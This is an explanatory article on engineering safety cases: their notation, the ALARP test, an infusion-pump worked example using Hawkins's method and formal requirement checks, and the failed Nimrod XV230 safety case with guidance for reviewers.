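# Safety cases written by software developers: how they are built, checked and maintained

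## What a safety case is and who writes one

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write one to persuade a regulator, a customer or their own management that a system can enter or stay in service. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) lists military systems, offshore oil, rail transport and nuclear power among the fields whose rules require one. Most writers of safety cases have been safety engineers, who are trained to find hazards, assess risk and argue about safety. Developers, who design, code or train a system but don't specialise in safety, now write them too.

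The usual definition of a safety case has changed. In 1998 Adelard, a British safety consultancy, defined it as "a documented body of evidence" that provides a convincing and valid argument. Later British defence standards put the argument first, defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The change matters because a reader given only test reports, without the argument, cannot tell what the reports are meant to show or whether they are enough.

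The same method works for other properties, such as security and reliability. An argument for any of these properties is called an assurance case, and a safety case is one kind.

### The parts of the argument

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example. Evidence is a test result, analysis, review or record that an author offers to support a claim. A reasoning step explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, justifies a larger claim. Context specifies the system version, use, setting and assumptions under which the claim should hold.

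Authors often draw all this as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, has six main elements. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) uses an electric kettle as a teaching example, and a kettle is simple enough to show all six. The invented argument below is for a kettle in which a small program switches the heater off. The GSN version is on the left and the claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) version is on the right.

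| GSN element and shape | Text in the kettle argument | Place in CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (rectangle) | G1: The kettle is acceptably safe for boiling water in a home kitchen. | Top claim |
| Context (rounded box) | C1: Kettle model 3 with program version 1.4 | Text inside the top claim |
| Strategy (parallelogram) | S1: Argument over each hazard in the hazard log | Argument |
| Assumption (oval marked A) | A1: The hazard log lists every credible hazard. | Text inside the argument |
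| Justification (oval marked J) | J1: The hazards have separate causes, so the argument can treat them separately. | Text inside the argument |
| Goal | G2: The heater switches off within ten seconds in a dry kettle. | Subclaim |
| Goal | G3: A user cannot touch a live part. | Subclaim |
| Solution (circle) | Sn1: Report of 500 dry-boil trials (for G2) | Evidence |
| Solution | Sn2: Insulation test report (for G3) | Evidence |

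A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm, such as a hot element in an empty kettle. The hazard log is the running record of known hazards, their causes, the measures against them and the remaining risk.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, maintains the rules of the notation. Under its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the arrows from G1 through S1 to G2 and G3 mean that if both lower goals are true, G1 is true. A solution is only a reference to a piece of evidence, not a claim. An assumption is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" that applies to everything beneath the element it is attached to, whereas a justification applies only to the element itself. A chain of arrows may not lead from a goal back to the same goal.

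A1 is the weak point of the kettle argument. If the log leaves out scalding by steam, G2 and G3 can both be true and the kettle can still burn someone's hand. Drawing the diagram doesn't fix this, and SCSC says plainly that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. But the diagram makes A1 visible, so a reader can object to it.

In CAE, the writer may omit the argument node when the step will be obvious to the intended readers. Bloomfield and Bishop, who both worked at Adelard, defend putting context and assumptions in running text, arguing that they are often too rich and complicated for boxes. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), by the computer scientist John Rushby, says that CAE and GSN otherwise differ mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows, with CAE placing more stress on the justification of each step and GSN on the structure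 of the whole. Rushby criticises both notations because parts of their meaning, such as exactly how an assumption bears on the claims around it, have no precise definition.

The step from evidence to claim is also uncertain, because five hundred successful trials do not prove that the heater will switch off on the next one. Rushby calls this kind of step inductive, meaning that the premises strongly suggest the conclusion but do not guarantee it. He would allow doubt only about the evidence and make the upper steps as strict as a proof. For the kettle, A1 would then have to become a claim supported by a hazard analysis. He admits that nobody yet knows whether real projects can meet that standard.

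In a safety case, confidence is how strongly the argument and evidence justify believing a claim. It is different from safety. A well-made kettle with no test records may be safe, but its safety case would deserve little confidence. Some authors put a number on confidence. Reviewers test it by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

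### Checklists and prescriptive standards

Stroud illustrates assurance with a car's MOT certificate, the British record of a yearly roadworthiness test. The car passed in April 2026 with a nail in its front tyre, which the tester noted as something to monitor and repair if necessary. The certificate shows that the car met each item on a list on one day. It contains no argument about whether meeting those items makes the car safe to drive for the next twelve months.

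A prescriptive standard is far more demanding than a checklist, but it can also fail to explain why meeting its requirements is enough. For example, aviation regulators accept a set of guidelines called DO-178C as a way to certify aircraft software. It has 71 objectives for the most critical software. The applicant produces evidence for each, but the guidelines don't explain why these 71 are sufficient.

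Rushby tried to reconstruct the missing argument for one small part, the seven objectives for reviewing a program's high-level requirements. He took the underlying claim to be that these requirements correctly represent those of the aircraft system, meaning that they contain everything the system needs and nothing else. He found objectives that matched both parts of this claim, but had to work out the purpose of the other five. One of the five is that every requirement be verifiable. Rushby reads this as a way of raising confidence, since engineers can check a clear, testable requirement against the system's needs more reliably than a vague one.

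The gap makes it hard for a company to justify a new method. DO-178C lets a company substitute a new method for an established one if it can explain why the new method meets the safety objectives, but the guidelines give no such explanation for their own methods. Bloomfield and Bishop, whose slogan for a safety case is "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried", raise a broader objection. If a company has carried out every mandated action and an accident follows, the rules and the people who wrote them get the blame, although the company is legally responsible for safety. Rules also distil past experience, so they suit new technology badly and may prevent the best current practice.

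Defenders of prescriptive standards can point to a strong record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious aeroplane incident had originated in faulty software, though some came from faulty requirements, which are outside the scope of DO-178C. Many specialists also debate a standard before it is published, while a one-off safety case may have no readers beyond its developers and a regulator. For that reason Rushby, who broadly supports assurance cases, wants authors to start from templates that the wider community has examined closely.

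### From mine shafts to software

Early British safety law dealt with one danger at a time. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. New legislation then required at least two outlets for every seam. Such a law prevents a repeat of the same accident but does little to prevent other kinds.

In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens proposed that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals without dictating methods. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. After an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people that same year, the new Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, drafted rules requiring hazardous sites to produce something very close to a safety case. According to Rushby, the nuclear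 industry had already been using safety cases for reactor designs since the Windscale accident of 1957.

The offshore oil industry kept an older system of work permits until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Barrell (1992), who ran HSE's offshore division while it drafted the new regulations, observed that it often takes a major accident to make industry and legislators look hard at their existing controls. Reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75 percent within a decade, but HSE and the industry were acting on Cullen's other recommendations in the same years, so the fall is weak evidence for safety cases in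 particular.

Safety cases began to cover software in the nuclear industry. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown. Safety cases at the time were long narratives, and the engineers had no good way to include a computer in one. Nobody can test every path through even a moderately large program, so test results alone could not show that the software was safe. The engineers therefore required an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals.

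A written safety argument could still be hard to find. In *Safety Case Development* (1995), Wilson, Kelly and McDermid describe having to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the reasoning in them. They often did find a convincing argument, "but the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader". Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) grew out of this work. In 1997 the Ministry of Defence revised its software standard, Def Stan 00-55, which Bloomfield and Bishop identify as the first standard to explicitly require a safety case for software.

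### How safe is safe enough

No kettle is free of risk, so the word "acceptably" in G1 needs a threshold. The residual risk, the risk that remains after all measures are in place, must fall below it. Civil aviation sets the threshold by severity, so failures with worse consequences must be rarer. A failure that could prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the working life of all aeroplanes of the type.

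Under British law, the test is instead whether the people in charge could reasonably have done more. They must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may decline a safety measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two.

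This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The duty falls mainly on employers and the operators of hazardous sites, but the kettle can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a second cut-out switch would prevent £120,000 worth of harm from burns and fires. It would add 20 pence to the cost of each of a million kettles, or £200,000 in all, but save the maker £30,000 in returned goods. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* compares the net sacrifice, here £170,000, with the benefit. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the switch, but under ALARP the maker should fit it, because few people would call a cost of 1.4 times the benefit grossly disproportionate.

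HSE sets no fixed ratio for "gross" disproportion and acknowledges that the courts have offered little guidance beyond Edwards, so where it begins is a matter of judgement. Under this rule, a British safety case must also record which further measures the company considered and why it rejected them, because test reports on the existing measures cannot show that further ones would have cost too much.

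### Authors, reviewers and decision-makers

The author builds the argument and gathers the evidence. An independent reviewer, who neither built the system nor answers to those who did, then judges the case. The decision-maker may be a regulator, a customer or a senior manager, and can accept the case, refuse it or ask for more evidence. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) recommends using the case for decisions throughout the system's life, including when to retire the system, and warns against treating the case as a document that merely satisfies an obligation. Members of the public who bear the risk also have an interest in the case, but they seldom get to read it. Bloomfield and Bishop note that few safety cases are public, for reasons of security and confidentiality.

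Independent checks guard against both conflicts of interest and confirmation bias. An author who has spent a year arguing that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The British nuclear industry therefore asks for two separate lines of support for complex software. In the scheme that Stroud presents, one line shows that the manufacturer followed good practice, and the other consists of checks by people independent of the manufacturer. The same use of a technique cannot count towards both.

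Safety engineers bring methods to this work that programmers seldom learn, and Wilson and colleagues list the common ones. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the design and asks what would happen under each deviation, such as too much flow, too little or none. A fault tree starts from a hazard and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For example, the kettle's temperature sensor sticks and the backup cut-out also fails. Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis works the other way, from each part that might fail to the consequences. An event tree follows a single event forward, branching wherever a safeguard might work or fail. No one method is enough, and the results have to agree with each other. Specialists do not always achieve this, as Wilson and colleagues found "surprising inconsistencies" between such analyses in practical safety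 cases.

Programmers mostly learn to write code that meets its requirements and to test that it does. The kettle's program could pass every test and still leave the heater on when limescale coats the sensor, because nobody wrote a requirement for that case. Much of a safety engineer's training is in finding missing requirements like this one.

Developers have knowledge of the design that an outside specialist lacks. Wilson and colleagues observed that a safety case often depends on a few key people who know the system deeply, but whose assumptions and reasons for design decisions are never written down. Companies also tended to write the case after construction, when much of that engineering judgement was hard to recover. A developer who writes the case during the work can record those reasons while they are fresh, but may overlook the same hazards in the argument that they missed in the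 design.

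## An infusion pump: building the argument step by step

An infusion pump delivers a drug or other fluid into a patient at a controlled rate. Its software drives a motor according to the settings that a nurse or patient enters, so a small fault can change the dose. *Ambulatory chemotherapy*, a review of outpatient cancer treatment, gives the example of a pump that registers a rate of 10 millilitres an hour as 100.

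### Why the FDA asked for safety cases

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* links 710 deaths to those reports but ties only 14 cases of death or serious harm directly to the use of a pump, so the totals are a poor measure of how often pumps hurt people. The reports are more useful for showing what went wrong. The most common problems included software error messages, confusing controls, failed batteries and alarms, and doses that were too large or too small. Some makers reported the problem as "unknown", and later analysis linked many of these cases to design faults that the maker could have corrected during development. The most serious class of recall had also become much more common since 2003.

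FDA published draft guidance for pump makers in 2010 and the final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, in 2014. The guidance is not binding, so makers may meet the legal requirements another way. But for most pumps, the law requires the maker to show that a new model is as safe and effective as one already on the market. FDA expected most new or modified pumps to differ technically from the older model, and recommended organising the evidence in a safety case.

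FDA wants the case to make a claim about the pump's safety for stated users in stated conditions. The argument should then show that the maker has dealt with the causes of four hazards: delivery errors (too much, too little or too late), the wrong drug, contamination, and injuries such as burns or electric shock. FDA supplies eight tables of example causes but expects each maker to do its own analysis and add to them. It also recommends:

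- a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete
- reasons for the acceptance limit set for each safety measure
- a trace from every hazardous situation to a safety measure, and from every measure to a check on the final design
- static analysis, which examines code without running it, of all the pump's software
- for every known bug left in the software, an explanation of why it could not cause harm.

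FDA lets the maker choose the format. It advises writing the case while developing the device, because removing a hazard may cost more once the design is finished. Writing the case takes considerable work. When a commenter objected that makers would have to reassess each hazard at several stages of development, FDA agreed that the reporting would take more than an hour and revised its estimate.

### Three faults and a method for avoiding them

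The FDA describes what a safety case should contain but says less about how to build one. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a procedure for building one and works through the first steps for an insulin pump.

Hawkins, a researcher at the University of York, wants to prevent three faults in safety cases. The first is confirmation bias. The second is writing the case after the design is finished, when it can no longer influence the design and there is pressure to show that the product is safe. The third is treating the case as required paperwork that nobody will use. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, criticised its safety case for this. The faults reinforce each other, because an author who starts late can do little except describe the finished system favourably.

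Hawkins sees no need for new notations or tools. His method changes the order of the work:

1. Develop one level of the argument about risk.
2. Look for challenges to that level.
3. Choose a way to answer each challenge.
4. Carry out the answers, then return to stage 1 for the next level.
5. Give the case to independent reviewers.
6. Monitor the system in use and update the case.

Hawkins calls defeaters "challenges". Here, authors must look for them after every level, while the design is still easy to change. Usually they leave this to a reviewer at the end.

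Hawkins also separates three kinds of argument that authors often mix together. The risk argument contains only claims about the system that directly concern how a hazard arises or how the design controls it. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust some part of the risk argument, such as the qualifications of the people who compiled the hazard log. An operational argument covers what happens after delivery, such as training and maintenance. Markers on the diagram link the three. Without this separation, a reader may have to read pages about staff competence to find what prevents an overdose.

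### The boundary, the intended use and the first claims

For stage 1, Hawkins borrows six steps from Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis at York. The safety case's author states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, defines the strategy's terms, and writes the smaller claims that the strategy requires. The author repeats these five steps until a claim is small enough to support directly with evidence, then cites that evidence as the sixth step.

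The top claim in the example is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". Each part of it needs a definition:

- "Infusion pump" means the device in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers.
- "Routine use" means use that follows the user's guide, for conditions listed in the treatment guidelines.
- "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.

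FDA draws a wider boundary that includes the tubing, any network, the patient, the user and the surroundings. The choice of boundary affects which hazards the author will find. For example, a nurse who misreads the display is part of FDA's system but not part of the pump as shipped. A programmer might be tempted to draw an even narrower boundary, around just the code.

The strategy is to address each hazard in the log separately. Hawkins's log has three: low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), high blood sugar (hyperglycaemia) and infection. Each becomes a claim that the maker has adequately addressed the risk. When stage 2 begins, the argument is still only a proposal, with no support yet for any of the three claims.

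### Looking for ways the pump may be unsafe

Hawkins goes through the first level element by element and finds five challenges. The safety case's author can answer a challenge by showing that it is wrong, changing the system or the argument, adding a confidence argument, adding an operational argument, or monitoring the pump in use.

| Challenge | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured. | A confidence argument about the engineers, the review and the control of documents |
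| A user may modify the pump. | A rebuttal: tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Hospital staff may not follow the user's guide. | An operational argument based on training records and audits |
| The hazard log may be incomplete. | A confidence argument about how the team compiled the log, and a system for users to report new hazards |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which are not in the log. | A new entry in the log and a fourth claim under the top claim |

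The allergy challenge shows the method working as intended. An author looking only for supporting evidence would have had no reason to search the history of other pumps, and could have finished an argument that seemed complete but covered only three hazards.

The rebuttal about tampering is less convincing. FDA lists tampering by patients at home among the causes that makers should consider, and if a pump accepts software updates, its software can change after it leaves the factory without anyone opening the housing. Hawkins allows the answer to a challenge to be challenged in turn. He advises keeping the record of challenges and answers in a separate view, so that reviewers can inspect it without losing sight of the main argument.

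### From an overdose to the software

Hawkins's example stops at the first level, before it reaches any software. The next pass through the loop would start from the claim about hypoglycaemia. Low blood sugar is, strictly speaking, a harm to the patient. The pump state that can lead to it is over-delivery, so the developer has to ask how the pump could deliver too much.

According to FDA's tables, a broken valve may let the fluid run freely, or a user may enter the wrong drug concentration. In the software, an error in stored data may corrupt a command to the motor, or the pump may lose track of earlier doses.

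Public documents for a different kind of pump let us follow one software cause to its end. At FDA's request, the Open PCA Pump project produced a realistic set of development documents for a patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump. The pump delivers a slow background flow of pain relief, and the patient can press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. The drug library limits the total volume in any given period. Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements*, translated the main requirements into formal logic and used a reasoning program to look for ways to exceed that limit.

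They found one. The requirements made the pump refuse any bolus that would take the total over the limit, but had no equivalent rule for the background flow. The times in one of their scenarios fit a background flow of 0.1 ml a minute, boluses of 1 ml, and a limit of 26.5 ml in any four hours. Suppose the patient asks for a bolus 40, 80 and 120 minutes after the pump starts. At the third request the pump has delivered 12 ml of background flow and two boluses. A third bolus would bring the total to 15 ml, well below the limit, so the pump grants it. After 235 minutes the background flow has reached 23.5 ml, and the three boluses bring the total to the 26.5 ml limit. Five minutes later the patient is half a millilitre over the limit, and stays there until the first bolus drops out of the four-hour period.

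If the patient makes the same three requests 240, 280 and 320 minutes after the start, the pump refuses the last one because it has already delivered 24 ml of background flow and two boluses in the previous four hours. A tester who tried only these later requests would conclude that the limit worked.

The people who wrote the specification confirmed that they had left the rule out by accident. When Vašíček and colleagues added it to their model and repeated the same searches, they found no overdose, though they note that this does not prove an overdose is impossible.

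A safety case author who wrote a claim for each way the pump delivers the drug would find the same gap as Vašíček and colleagues, who were not writing a safety case. The author could cite and test a requirement for a bolus, but would have no requirement to cite for the background flow. Further tests against the existing requirements would not supply one, and the design has to change before the claim about the background flow can be true.

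One change would be for the pump to allow for future background flow when it decides whether to grant a bolus, but it would then start refusing the patient extra pain relief sooner. Another would be to slow the background flow as the total approaches the limit. Even the slowest setting, which keeps the needle from clotting, delivers some of the drug, so the pump would have to slow down before it reached the limit. A clinician has to choose which rule the programmer implements. The FDA asks makers to consider hazards that a safety measure may itself create, for example by acting too early or too late.

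### Writing the claims and choosing the evidence

Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, argue that evidence can be judged sufficient only against the specific claim it supports. The next level for the analgesia pump, written here as an illustration, might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The limit in the drug library is safe for this drug and these patients. | Clinical data and a pharmacist's review |
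| The software refuses any bolus that would take the total over the limit. | Tests just below, at and just above the limit |
| The software slows or stops all other delivery before the total exceeds the limit. | A search of the requirements model, and tests with boluses soon after the start |
| No run-time error corrupts the recorded total. | Static analysis or proof |
| The recorded total matches the volume that leaves the pump. | Flow measurements at the lowest, middle and highest rates |

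Even if all five claims are true, a patient could still receive an overdose from a syringe of the wrong concentration, so that cause needs its own claim. For each test, FDA expects the maker to state the requirement, how the tested unit relates to the finished pump, the pass criteria, the method and the results.

Proof can replace some testing. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (Jean, 2025), a master's dissertation on a syringe pump, describes a programming language whose tools can prove properties of code. At the level called Silver, the tools prove that the program will not fail with run-time errors, such as a number too large for its storage. At Gold, they prove that chosen parts of the code meet their written specifications. A Silver proof would support the claim about run-time errors, and a Gold proof could support the claim about refusing a bolus. Neither could show that the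 limit is clinically right, and code proved to meet the original PCA requirements would still have allowed the overdose.

The same mistake can occur at every level of a design. In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues examined an aircraft system that had a separate software component to block unsafe commands. The plan included testing the whole system, each module and the smallest units of code. The unit tests compared the code with its detailed design, so they could count as evidence of safety only if a further argument showed that the design correctly captured the original safety rules.

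Authors sometimes leave a claim without evidence. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reproduces a safety case for a generic PCA pump which claims that "Overinfusion" is mitigated but gives no supporting argument or evidence. In GSN, the author can mark such a claim as undeveloped, which is useful while work continues, but a reviewer still has no grounds for accepting it.

### Argument patterns

In *Safety Case Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid observed that engineers reuse the same approaches to arguing safety, especially within one field. An argument pattern is a template for such an approach, with blanks for the details of a particular system. The FDA encourages pump makers to use patterns, provided they check that each one suits the new device.

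Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, offer five patterns that fit together. One of them, the High-Level Software Safety Argument Pattern, starts from the claim "{software Y} is acceptably safe to operate within {system Z}". The fixed part of the argument runs from this claim to each hazard that the software could contribute to, and then to each contribution. It also includes a claim that all the contributions have been identified correctly, and an assumption that all the system's hazards have been identified.

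The author has to describe the software, the system and its operating context, then list the hazards and the software's contributions to them. For the analgesia pump, the hazard would be over-delivery. One contribution would be "the software continues the background flow after the total reaches the limit", and another would be "the software registers the wrong rate". After filling in these blanks, the author still has to support the claim about each contribution, and the claim that the list is complete, with the other patterns, further analysis and evidence.

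The main danger is mistaking a completed template for a complete argument. An author who listed only the contributions that involve a bolus could fill every blank and still miss the background flow. Hawkins and Kelly warn that the analysis of the whole system may not have identified the software's contributions adequately, in which case the author has to extend it. Authors can also weaken an argument by replacing a difficult claim with an assumption. The catalogue allows this at some points in a companion pattern but warns that it significantly reduces assurance. The Safety Critical Systems Club, which now hosts a version of the catalogue, says that parts of it need revising to match the current GSN standard.

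Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues tried the patterns on the aircraft system and on a driverless off-road vehicle. The researchers who worked on the vehicle had never used the patterns and had little experience of safety cases. They were confused at first because their requirements described what the vehicle should do, such as keeping to its last good path after losing its satellite signal, while the pattern required the corresponding failure. They rewrote the requirement as a failure of the software to find a safe route without that signal. After that they found the patterns fairly easy to apply, but they had started from an existing hazard analysis.

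These results are encouraging but weak evidence that patterns make systems safer. Two of the evaluators had helped create the patterns, and there was no comparison group working without them. Gleirscher and Kugele's survey of work on design and argument patterns, *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), found a lack of research on how patterns improve claims about system safety.

### What a developer can do alone

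Developers can do a large part of this work themselves, but almost every step includes a judgement that needs clinical or safety knowledge.

| Step | A developer could do alone | Needs other knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary and use | Describe the software version and its connections to other parts | Clinical: which patients, drugs and settings count as routine |
| Hazards | Search recalls and complaints about similar pumps | Clinical: what a wrong dose does to a patient. Safety: how to run a structured hazard study |
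| Software causes | Trace how data and commands could go wrong | Safety: how software faults combine with hardware faults and user errors |
| Requirements | Turn an agreed limit into a rule that can be tested | Clinical: the limit, and what the pump should do near it |
| Evidence | Write tests, run static analysis and prove code | Safety: whether the evidence is strong enough for the risk |
| Challenges | Question the code, the tests and the design documents | Clinical: how people misuse pumps. Safety: which hazards are missing |
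| Independent review | None of it | A reviewer who did not build the pump |

Jean's dissertation shows how a programmer can mistake the effects of hazards even with good source material. Jean adapted a generic list of pump hazards whose sources included manufacturers, users and clinicians. In the adapted table, air in the line leads to an overdose and low resistance to flow leads to an underdose. The reverse is more plausible, because air takes the place of the drug and low resistance lets fluid flow faster. No proof tool would detect this error, because the tools check code against its specification, not against what happens in the tube.

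## The Nimrod aircraft: a specialist safety case that failed, and how to check one

Safety specialists make serious mistakes too. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod fleet's safety case, completed in 2005, was meant to find dangers like the one that destroyed XV230.

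Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent inquiry, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009. In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

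### Who wrote the case and who signed it off

From September 2002, British regulations required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in 2001. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had built the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

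BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open", with work still to do, and 30 percent "unclassified", with no risk rating. For many of these hazards, the company only vaguely recommended further work. Hazard H73, a fire started by a hot-air pipe called the cross-feed duct, was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems' representatives gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

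The ministry's team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully. It left a relatively junior person to manage the project without enough supervision, and accepted the work. It then rated the outstanding risks itself and marked H73 "tolerable", so it helped write the case that it approved as the customer. According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that the analysis had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

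QinetiQ should have caught the problem. It sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting and signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. BAE Systems apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this carelessness to the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved believed they were only writing down what they already knew. But the aircraft had changed during those years. The makers fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989. When work on the safety case started, the full combination had been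 flying for only about twelve years.

There was also a warning in November 2004, while the case was still in progress, when a duct supplying the air-conditioning unit burst on another Nimrod. The ministry had other worries at the time, including a 3 percent budget cut between 2000 and 2003 and assumed efficiency savings of 3 percent a year, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review. Haddon-Cave also compared the ministry with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* lists "success-engendered optimism" among the causes common to both.

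### What the authors got wrong

The fire began in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment next to a fuel tank. The crew could not reach it, as Haddon-Cave explained in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017). A fire there needed fuel and something hot enough to light it, and the safety case contained reassuring statements about both. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, compares those statements with the facts.

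| What the authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| The cross-feed duct is in use only when the engines start. | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight to supply the extra air conditioning. |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts. |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006. |
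| A fire detection and suppression system protects the area. | The area had neither. |

The safety case also missed a route by which fuel could enter the bay. During mid-air refuelling, a full tank could overflow through a valve just forward of the bay. The fuel could then run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals. Earlier flights had shown that this could happen.

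Haddon-Cave thought an overflow of this kind was the most likely source of the fuel, with a leaking coupling second. The RAF's Board of Inquiry had considered the two equally probable. If he was right, the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and tests of either part would have found nothing wrong. The infusion pump overdose had a similar cause. The software met its requirements, but the requirements allowed the overdose.

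The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have corrected several of these errors. Aircrew knew when the duct was on, and maintenance crews knew how often couplings leaked. But operators at RAF Kinloss, a Nimrod base, did not know that the safety case existed. The full version was available from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

### Checking the claims, the evidence and the reasoning

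A reviewer can ask whether the claims are clear, whether the evidence supports them, and whether the reasoning holds. It helps to ask these questions separately, because a tidy argument can make a false statement look plausible, and a lot of accurate data can hide a gap in the reasoning.

A clear claim is one that a reviewer could in principle show to be false. The UK government's manual gives the example of a claim that all aircrew are qualified, which is untrue on most units because trainees also fly. The manual replaces it with the claim that everyone is either qualified or under instruction from a qualified instructor, which is realistic and can be checked against records. The Nimrod safety case cited in-service data for its statement that a fuel pipe was unlikely to leak. A reviewer should have asked who made that judgement, from which years of data, and whether it applied to one coupling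 or to the whole fleet.

To check the evidence, a reviewer has to compare it with the actual system. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, tells its inspectors that a safety case should reflect the current state of a plant, including modifications, ageing and the way people operate it. A reviewer could have found out whether the Nimrod's dry bay had a fire suppression system by opening the bay and looking. Haddon-Cave complained that auditors tend to examine how a safety case was produced instead of its substance, and he cited a former railway inspector's remark that audits had "tended to chase paper trails".

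To check the reasoning, a reviewer assumes the evidence is true and asks whether the conclusion follows. Even if the Nimrod's insulation had been perfect, and the surface of the duct therefore cooler than the air inside it, the surface could still have been hot enough to ignite fuel. The safety case also needed a measured surface temperature and the temperature at which the fuel ignites.

Rushby wants the upper steps of a safety case to be as strict as a proof, and he thinks it is essential to separate reasoning from subject matter. In logic, if A implies B and A is true, B follows whatever A and B mean. He regrets the influence on safety cases of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose approach, in his view, gives up this separation. Toulmin studied arguments in fields such as ethics, where people may not agree on the starting points. Hawkins is more sympathetic and includes two elements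 common in Toulmin-style arguments: rebuttals, which describe exceptions to a claim, and qualifiers, which state how probable it is. Rushby concedes that there is no generally accepted way to judge an argument whose steps are strong but not certain.

Reviewers can still look for familiar mistakes in reasoning, known as fallacies:

- Circular reasoning assumes what it sets out to prove. The Nimrod's authors and advisers started from the belief that the aircraft was safe.
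- A hasty generalisation relies on too little experience, or on experience of something different. Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft had changed.
- The fallacy of composition infers that a whole is safe because each part is. The valve and the duct could each work correctly and together cause a fire.
- An appeal to authority is weak when the authority has not examined the matter. QinetiQ's approval added nothing, because it had not read the reports.
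- An argument from ignorance treats a lack of proof of danger as proof of safety. The ministry's rating of H73 comes close, since nobody had assessed the hazard properly.
- An assumption may turn into a fact as the document goes on. ONR gives a nuclear example, in which the author first assumes that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive a fire, and later treats this as established. The Nimrod inquiry offers no clear equivalent.

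The statement about fire suppression referred to a system that did not exist, but it was not a fallacy. Such a system would have been a good reason to worry less about a fire, so a reviewer who checked only the logic would have passed the statement.

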